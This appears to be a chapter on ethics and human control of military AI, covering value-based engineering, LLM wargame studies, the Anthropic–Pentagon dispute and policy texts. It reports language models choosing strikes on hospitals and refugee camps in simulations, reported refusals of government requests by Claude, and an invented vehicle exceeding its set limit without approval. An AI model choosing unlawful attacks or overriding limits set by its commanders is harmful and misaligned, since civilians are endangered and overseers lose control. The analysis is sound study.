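Value-based engineering begins by consulting more of the people a military system affects than just the commander. *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"*, a 2023 study by Hofstetter and Verbovszky from the Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, applies this approach to AI for the German armed forces. It follows IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard for addressing ethical concerns during system design. "Innere Führung", literally "inner leadership", is the moral code of the German forces. It treats soldiers as citizens in uniform who must judge for themselves whether an order is moral and legal.

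Hofstetter and Verbovszky use the example of the Gepard, an air-defence tank with a crew of three, which AI would operate with nobody on board. The process has five main steps:

1. The team defines the system and its setting. It has to decide, for instance, whether to include the companies that supply the sensor data. A demonstration vehicle mainly concerns auditors, parliament and researchers, whereas one that fights in Ukraine also affects soldiers, civilians and opposing governments.
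2. The people affected consider the system from three ethical viewpoints. They ask about its consequences, about duties that hold whatever the consequences, and about character, such as whether operating from a distance would make soldiers careless about killing.
3. A "value lead", a specialist trained in ethics as well as technology, groups the answers under core values. A demand that the vehicle never fire without authorisation comes under human dignity. The people affected approve the groups, and the team ranks them.
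4. The team turns the values into requirements that someone can test. To support authorisation, the vehicle might display the probability that a target is legitimate, a countdown of the seconds in which firing would still be useful, and a button that lets it engage.
5. The team lists what could undermine each requirement and adds safeguards, such as testing the countdown on data that the developers did not use.

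This record lets an auditor trace a button back to the person who asked for it. It also shows how much of the meaning of human dignity can be lost when the value is turned into a button. Testers can check whether the countdown is accurate, but not whether an operator who presses the button with two seconds left has exercised any judgement. The countdown may encourage the operator to fire before time runs out. A successful test shows only that the vehicle meets the requirement as written, although Hofstetter and Verbovszky write that the process makes the ethics of an AI measurable. If the displayed probability in their example, 98.9 percent, is well calibrated, about 11 of every 1,000 such targets will not be legitimate.

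They treat errors that threaten a core value separately from ordinary software risks. They say the team should study the consequences of the technology and take precautions as early as possible, rather than simply rank such an error with the others.

The study draws on 2022 interviews with ten German officers, and some of their answers would probably not have occurred to a programmer. One officer thought a commander should be free to decide whether to use an AI at all. The same officer said that an AI's decision might lead to fewer deaths among the force's own troops and still be more terrible for the bereaved, who would have no one to talk to about it. The officers used the word "values" for many things. A general expected some people to say, "Ethical is when we win and they lose." The standard deals with such disagreement through the theory of Max Scheler, a German philosopher who held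 that values exist independently of anyone's opinion. Many philosophers reject that view, and a team that accepted it would still not know which officer is right.

The study acknowledges that the ten officers are not a representative sample, and it reports no interviews with civilians who might live near the vehicle's targets. Hofstetter runs a software company and was also responsible for applying the standard in GhostPlay, the defence AI project that includes the university's observatory. The study explains the method clearly but does not compare a system built with it to one built without it.

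### What language models chose in simulated wars

Language models come with tendencies that no officer specified. Their developers train them on vast amounts of text and then adjust their behaviour, mostly with civilian customers in mind. Drinkall, at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested how three models behaved when they controlled countries in a simulated air war.

Each simulation had six anonymous countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn, a country could choose three actions from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five kinds hit military targets such as airbases. Five hit dual-use targets, such as ports and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians and which an attacker may sometimes lawfully hit. The other five hit places Drinkall classed as civilian, including a hospital and a refugee camp. After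 each turn, a separate program summarised what had happened. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

To measure harm, he assigned each civilian and dual-use strike a number of casualties, averaged from three real attacks on similar targets. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 casualties and one on a hospital as 210. The casualty rows in the table show the average number per civilian or dual-use strike.

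| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | about 67% | about 33% | about 17% |
| Civilian-target strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Casualties per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Casualties per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

All three models sometimes chose illegal attacks, and they chose more harmful strikes as the war went on. LLaMA-3.1 was clearly more likely than the other two to hit at least one civilian target. The difference between GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 could be due to chance. The region made little difference to strikes on civilian targets.

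The percentages in the first row make the models' typical behaviour sound worse than it was. In each simulation, six countries can take three actions on each of 14 turns, which makes up to 252 choices, and a single strike on a civilian target is enough for the simulation to count. A program that chose at random from the list would make about 42 such strikes per simulation. Even LLaMA-3.1 made only a twelfth as many, so it usually avoided them. The exceptions are still serious, because they include bombing a hospital.

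A fixed limit that blocked any strike with 35 or more casualties would have stopped every civilian-target strike, since these start at 64, but none of the dual-use strikes, which range from 5 to 30. Even at 5 casualties each, fifteen dual-use strikes would cause 75, so a limit on each strike needs to go with a limit on the total.

Drinkall gives several reasons for caution about the results. Half the actions on the list were strikes, which may have made the models more likely to attack. The casualty values come from very few past attacks and don't account for circumstances such as the time of day. The simulation also left out uncertain information. There were no human players for comparison, so the results can't show whether officers would have chosen fewer unlawful strikes. He also cites a hypothesis that abstract computer wargames make escalation more likely because they hide the harm to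 people, which may apply here because choosing from a menu of 30 actions is fairly abstract.

The menu also made the moral question unusually easy to see by labelling a refugee camp as a refugee camp. A model that would never choose a target labelled as a school could still have recommended striking the one in Minab, because that school's record was false. The benchmark measures whether a model will knowingly choose an unlawful attack, but not whether it can recognise one when the data is bad.

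Another way to test a model is to give it openly unlawful orders and count how often it refuses. Drinkall describes 2025 work of this kind by Mavi and colleagues, but argues that counting refusals doesn't test enough. A model could refuse every order to bomb a hospital and still routinely recommend power stations as targets without considering who depends on the electricity.

All three models are now old, and Drinkall did not test versions adapted for military use, so his rates are a poor guide to the models in Maven today. They do support his conclusion that choosing a model partly means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. An armed force would have to repeat the test for every new version, preferably alongside officers who face the same choices.

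### Whose values go in

A fixed limit usually expresses the state's values, through its laws and rules of engagement, while a system matched to one commander or medic expresses that person's values. Value-based engineering invites a wider public to take part, but Hofstetter and Verbovszky say the ranking of values must also consider the manufacturer's mission and economic interests, which gives the supplier formal influence. Civilians in the country under attack are the least likely to be included, though they have the most to lose.

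In 2026 a dispute over how much say a supplier should have over the military's use of its AI reached the American courts. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. That September, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to a court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says in the petition that it agreed to drop all its restrictions except bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

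Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that operational decisions belong to the military, and that the two exceptions concern broad areas of use. He has also argued that current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Tests of error rates could help to settle that factual claim, but no test of Claude will settle whether a government should be able to watch its own citizens on a large scale, because that is a value judgement.

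The Pentagon describes Anthropic's restrictions as wider than Anthropic does. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that under Anthropic's terms "you can't use our software for battlefield management applications" or for weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks. He argued that a supplier with such terms is a risk because the companies that serve the Pentagon develop weapons. Michael may have meant Anthropic's earlier or general terms, which would explain part of the difference. According to the same report, the military continued to use Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

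In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, a label it had normally reserved for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the two decisions in different courts, and in August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one of them as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She found no basis to believe that Anthropic "would actually sabotage its model", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, which appears to reprint an ABC News report.

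On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other decision by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a company does. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and within the contract, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

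The judges disagreed partly about how far a supplier can control a model after selling it. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in place. The majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited occasions when Claude had reportedly refused government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved these refusals.

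On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse. The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Until a court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their Pentagon work. The ruling doesn't stop other parts of the government from using it.

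The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a government that misuses force but not a company's management. A commander also needs to know before a battle what the software will refuse to do. But a commander can plan around a limit that the supplier has openly stated, and a government that dislikes the limit can buy from someone else. The Pentagon has done so, which makes the ban on contractors harder to justify than the decision to stop buying. Permitting "all lawful uses" also settles less than it appears to, because the law leaves many choices open, including most of those about ports and power stations.

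Replacing Claude removed Anthropic's two limits, but suppliers still influence how the software makes value judgements. Drinkall gave GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 the same scenarios, and they made different choices about whom to endanger, presumably because their makers had trained them differently. If the Pentagon wants its own values in the software, it will have to write them as requirements and test each supplier's model against them.

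## Dividing the work and keeping control with people

Testing a supplier's model shows what it tends to recommend, but someone still has to decide whether to act on each recommendation. Armed forces often answer worries about AI by pointing out that a person approves every strike. The value of that approval depends on what the person knew and could do, and on how much of the work the software had already done.

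### What meaningful human control requires

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people have the knowledge, time and power to determine the use of force. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be held responsible for a war crime if a machine had chosen the target. States have never agreed on a definition. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes two proposed definitions. A NATO research group held that people must be able to make informed choices early enough to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions. The system must respond to people's moral reasons, which they call tracking, and its actions must trace back to at least one person who designed or works with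 the system and properly understands the moral significance of those actions.

Suppose the ships have left the port, and the software still ranks the launcher first. The software fails the tracking condition, because its recommendation didn't change when the reason for the strike disappeared. If nobody who built or runs the software understood that it would do this, it also fails the tracing condition.

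Both proposals require more than a person's presence. According to Just Security, a legal and policy site, academic discussions divide weapons into "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" types. An in-the-loop system waits for a person to act, while an on-the-loop system acts unless a person stops it. These terms describe a person's position in the process, so an officer who approves a strike without reading the summary still counts as in the loop despite controlling very little.

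### Testing one approval

Approving a strike counts as judging it only if the person has the relevant information, enough time, the power to refuse and an understanding of the system's limits.

Suppose a major approves the strike on the truck at 14:10, and the log records her name. Her screen shows a label ("launcher, 0.92"), an estimate of 0.20 civilian casualties and a recommendation to use the small bomb.

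**Relevant information.** The image of the house is three weeks old, and the summary doesn't give its date. A second family has since moved in, so eleven people are at risk, not five.

**Enough time.** She has 24 minutes for four targets, or six minutes each. She can watch the drone video again, but she can't wait for another drone pass.

**Power to refuse.** *Human-controllable AI* (2025) holds that human choices must actually shape the outcome. For instance, if a doctor disputes a diagnostic program's conclusion, the program must accept the correction and the corrected result must take effect. The major can turn the aircraft back by pressing a "reject" button, but she would then have to justify herself in writing to a general who wants the port open by evening, while approving takes one click. Her refusal would also change nothing if the software offered the same truck to another officer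 ten minutes later.

**Understanding the limits.** She doesn't know that engineers calibrated the software in a place where launchers were far more common. In the earlier example, that difference meant a score of 0.92 corresponded to a real probability of about 0.32.

The major did exercise judgement, but she weighed a probable launcher against a family of five, when the truck was probably civilian and eleven people were in the house. As with the Patriot crews of 2003, more time would not have helped her by itself.

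No officer has ever fully met these conditions, so they work better as a way to grade approvals than as a minimum that every approval must reach. Commanders approved strikes based on short summaries long before AI, and a crew under missile attack can't wait for a second drone pass. It is reasonable to expect more when the strike can wait. But an officer who has only a label and a score has nobody to question, whereas a commander who doubted a summary could ask the analyst how she knew.

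An officer can meet all four conditions and still approve strikes without thinking. Airports insert pictures of fake weapons into the images that baggage screeners see, to check that the screeners are paying attention. A headquarters could likewise include strikes in its exercises that officers ought to refuse. If an officer approves all of them, his other approvals are weak evidence of judgement.

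### Three ways to divide the work

A "team design pattern" is a reusable arrangement that specifies who does which task and when tasks pass between team members. Three of these patterns place the difficult judgement at different points.

| Arrangement | Who makes the difficult judgement | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The machine advises and a person decides | The person, in every case | The person adopts the advice without checking it |
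| The machine takes routine cases and passes on difficult ones | The person, in cases that the machine recognises as difficult | The machine treats a difficult case as routine |
| People set limits and the machine acts within them | People, before any case arises | The situation changes, or the limits leave something out |

Van der Waa and colleagues compared versions of all three at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, with seven health professionals, three from hospitals and four who had done triage as volunteers. In a simulated pandemic with too few beds, each participant sent patients to intensive care, to a hospital ward or home. Patients got worse while they waited. In November 2020 each person triaged 16 patients alone, then worked through rounds with machine advice, with shared work and with an autonomous machine, always in that order. One person missed the shared round because of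 a technical fault. The researchers asked participants to think aloud and interviewed them afterwards.

When the machine only advised, participants felt responsible for the patients and in adequate control. But many took a conflicting recommendation as a sign that they should change their decision. They assumed the advice reflected what doctors in general would do, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best." The advice actually came from the answers of ten people with no medical expertise, whom the researchers had told to assume unlimited beds. The participants' feeling of control was therefore poor evidence that they were in control.

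When the machine shared the work, it took some patients and passed others to the person, who could change the allocation. Participants liked the speed and the power to overrule the machine. Most found it hard to keep track of everything, partly because the machine could fill a bed they needed for their own patients. Participants' average sense of responsibility was 4.16 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.58 when the machine only advised.

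In the last round, the machine made every decision using values that participants had stated in a questionnaire, and they could watch but not intervene. All of them found this uncomfortable. They didn't feel responsible for the decisions, although their own answers had shaped them. They could ask for explanations, but one remarked, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients."

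The paper gives three different counts of the participants who preferred the advisory arrangement (three, five and all seven). Six participants liked the autonomous machine least, and the seventh wanted it only with the power to overrule it. The study can suggest problems, but it can't reliably rank the arrangements because it had only seven participants and ran the rounds in a fixed order. It also didn't measure which arrangement led to better decisions about patients.

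### Difficult cases that look routine

The TNO machine's rules show how a machine can miss a difficult case. In the shared round, it scored each patient 3, 2 or 1 for severe, average or mild symptoms. It then adjusted the score by 0.25 for each of up to four personal characteristics, such as age or having children, based on the participant's questionnaire answers. If two patients had the same score and only one bed was left, it passed both to the person.

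Suppose a participant's only stated preference was that the machine should favour parents. Two patients with severe symptoms, one of whom has children, arrive when only one intensive care bed is free. Their scores are 3.25 and 2.75, so there is no tie, and the machine can give the parent the bed without passing the case to a person. If neither patient had children, a person would have decided. Someone who ticks a box in favour of parents may not have pictured this patient going without a bed, so answering the questionnaire may not amount to having judged this case.

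The same problem in targeting could involve large numbers. Suppose software handles 1,000 proposed strikes, 50 of which raise a difficult moral question. It recognises 40 of those and refers them to an officer, along with 95 of the 950 routine ones. The officer reviews 135 cases instead of 1,000, but the software handles the other 865 alone, including ten difficult ones.

Spot checks would help only a little. If the officer checks a random share s of those 865 cases, the chance of finding at least one of the ten is roughly 1 − (1 − s)¹⁰. Checking 5 percent, or 43 cases, gives a chance of about 40 percent. For a 90 percent chance, the officer would have to check about a fifth of the cases, or nearly 180, and would probably still miss most of the ten.

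*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) describes a pattern in which the person watches for moral questions and takes over when one arises. The machine doesn't have to recognise these questions, but the person has to follow everything it does, which several TNO participants found too demanding. Another pattern combines limits set in advance with a human decision just before the action. For a strike, this is the most cautious of these arrangements because the person can still respond if there are children in the yard. It needs a working radio link and enough time, and neither is certain when an enemy is jamming communications.

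### Meaningful human command

If people can't intervene during an attack, they could make the value judgements beforehand. In *Meaningful human command*, Kate Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", a document in which a commander authorises what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene. The commander would prepare it without time pressure and with expert advice, after first rehearsing with the system in simulation. The simulation would slow down a fast system, such as a cyber defence, until a person could follow each decision, and speed up a slow one, such as an undersea drone on a long patrol, to keep the commander's attention.

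Devitt holds that signing such a document makes commanders responsible only if they decide freely, know the likely consequences and are capable of the task. If staff give a commander only partial information to get a signature, the directive fails this test. The directive should also cover what the system will not do. She asks, for example, whether an autonomous vessel should reveal its position to help a boat full of stranded civilians.

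Devitt models her proposal on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. She acknowledges that these directives have helped some patients, such as people with dementia, but that much of the evidence shows no link to the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and few planning conversations cover what later happens. She replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions that people can plan for. This is plausible for a missile defence that protects one ship, but much less so for a search for launchers around a town. A patient accepts risks to her own body, whereas a military directive can endanger people who never agreed to it, such as the family behind the truck.

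Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase in a different sense. They propose extending mission command to machines. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation and its limits, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. In their view, meaningful human control requires a constant communications link, which an enemy can jam, and loses the speed that makes autonomous systems useful.

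They illustrate the idea with an invented story. A driverless vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers three routes, and the commander picks the middle one, which trades some speed for cover. The commander orders it to send a recommendation if a change of route would lengthen the trip by more than 5 percent. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour at once. The commander approves afterwards, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

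Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well, and the soldier might have died if the vehicle had waited for a reply. But the vehicle exceeded its limit without receiving one, and the good outcome was written into the story. If the limit had been a maximum number of civilian casualties, exceeding it because of a broken radio link would have been indefensible. An order to a machine therefore needs to distinguish limits the machine may exceed for the sake of the mission from limits it must never exceed.

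Separating what to achieve from how to achieve it also works less well for strikes. Choosing between the large bomb and the small one is part of the how, yet it largely determines what happens to the family. Hepworth and colleagues suggest that their approach could apply to all military AI, but they argue mainly from operations where people lose contact or have no time. A headquarters planning a strike on a depot for the next day has both, so it gains little by giving up a human decision.

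### Human agency through the whole life of a system

The major at 14:10 inherited choices that other people had made months earlier. To cover such choices, the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, an international expert group that the Dutch government set up in 2023, recommended governing a system's whole life, from design to retirement. According to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, the commission's central concern is that human judgement about the use of force may erode. The commission wants people to retain moral agency, meaning that they judge right and wrong in context and stay responsible for their choices. Hepworth and colleagues cite the same report for the idea that the commander's intent should inform each stage.

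In the truck example, the officials who buy the software can require it to show probabilities and image dates. Before choosing a cutoff, the engineers can ask commanders which error is worse. Testers can try the software in a town as well as on a range. Officers can report its mistakes, and someone can have the authority to withdraw it when the front moves to an area it doesn't suit.

The people who fit a system into existing procedures are easy to overlook. Suppose a headquarters requires two analysts to agree before it labels a vehicle military, and a staff officer decides that new software can count as one of them. Every label still has two signatures, but one human check is gone, and no engineer or general chose to remove it. The analyst's remark about the school in Minab was also lost through poor integration, and people could not have found it at the moment of approval, however carefully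 they checked.

Formal guidance on these details is often missing. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, offers five draft procedures for units because official doctrine does not yet provide them.

The life-cycle approach has its own weakness, because a buyer, an engineer and a tester can all exercise real judgement without knowing about this yard. A force could still use their involvement to justify giving the approving officer very little to do. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* argues that there is good reason to set a minimum of human agency in the process that leads to an attack. On that view, good design would not make up for an approval that fell below the minimum.

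### What official policy requires

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). It requires rigorous testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying its ambiguity. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and an official told Breaking Defense that it doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

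It also excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Software that only labels trucks and ranks options therefore seems to be excluded, unless it is part of a weapon. So the Pentagon's best-known text on human judgement may not cover the software that prepares most of what an approving officer sees.

American policy has been moving towards more autonomy in 2026. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported in June that the president had directed the armed forces to adopt AI faster. A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. That period ended in September, but no revised directive appears to be public.

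The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without releasing it. Bloomberg reviewed the text, and NDTV published Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes a future move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that future wars may require complete autonomy. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but this describes current practice and doesn't contradict the doctrine's chapter about the future.

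Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits beforehand. The policy may be changing. The Russian news site 72News briefly mentions a Financial Times report that Britain may let AI choose targets, but gives no details. NATO's members adopted six principles in 2021, including clear human responsibility and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

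These texts differ a good deal in their force.

| Text | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 of Additional Protocol I | Those who plan or decide on an attack do everything feasible to verify the target | Binding law for the treaty's parties |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Weapon designs that allow appropriate human judgement | Binding inside the Pentagon, which can change it |
| US targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Procedures for choosing targets, with a chapter on future AI | Guidance for commanders |
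| British policy, 2022 | Human involvement that suits the context | Government policy, not legislation |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Responsibility, reliability and the ability to switch systems off | Political commitment |
| Global Commission report, 2025 | Human moral agency through the whole life of a system | Advice |

New binding rules are under discussion. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported on one proposal in July, but the panel's approval doesn't make it law. On 21 November, states at a UN weapons conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group may recommend a binding treaty, but the states did not agree to negotiate one. The International Committee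 of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed negotiations the month before. Even a strong treaty on such weapons might not cover software that leaves the final approval to a person.

### Who answers for a mistake

Hepworth and colleagues argue that there is always a chain of human responsibility for an AI system, because people decide to build, buy and deploy it. They would hold the team and the unit accountable as well as the person at the screen. But a long chain can leave each person or group with little responsibility, and a court can't imprison a unit as it can an officer.

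The opposite danger is that one person takes the blame for everyone. Devitt borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for this. Just as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash, the last person in the process absorbs the blame for a failure he or she could hardly have prevented. If the log of the notional strike contains only a name and a time, investigators will look first at the major.

A fuller record would lead them further. It could include

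- the version of the software, its cutoff and where engineers had calibrated it;
- what the screen showed, including the date of each image;
- what the officer opened, and for how long;
- who last changed the target's record, and whether anyone had objected.

Such a record would show that a planner used a three-week-old image without its date, and that someone moved the software to a new region without recalibrating it. It would also be evidence against an officer who approved forty strikes in ten minutes. Records can therefore make accountability more precise than it was when staff passed on information in conversations and slides.

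Logs have limits too. An officer who knows that the software records every click may open each image for thirty seconds without looking at it. Even a complete record may show only that a dozen people each made a small mistake or followed a reasonable instruction. International criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge, so careless steps by several people can lead to a family's death without any of them committing a war crime. The state still has to answer for the result, because Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes each party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do.

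A force can reduce the confusion by naming the people responsible for each task in advance. For example, one person must keep the target records current, another must check the calibration and a third approves the strike. Each of them needs the time and authority to do the job. Otherwise they become more crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Outside investigators also need access to the records, which they still lack for Lavender and Minab.
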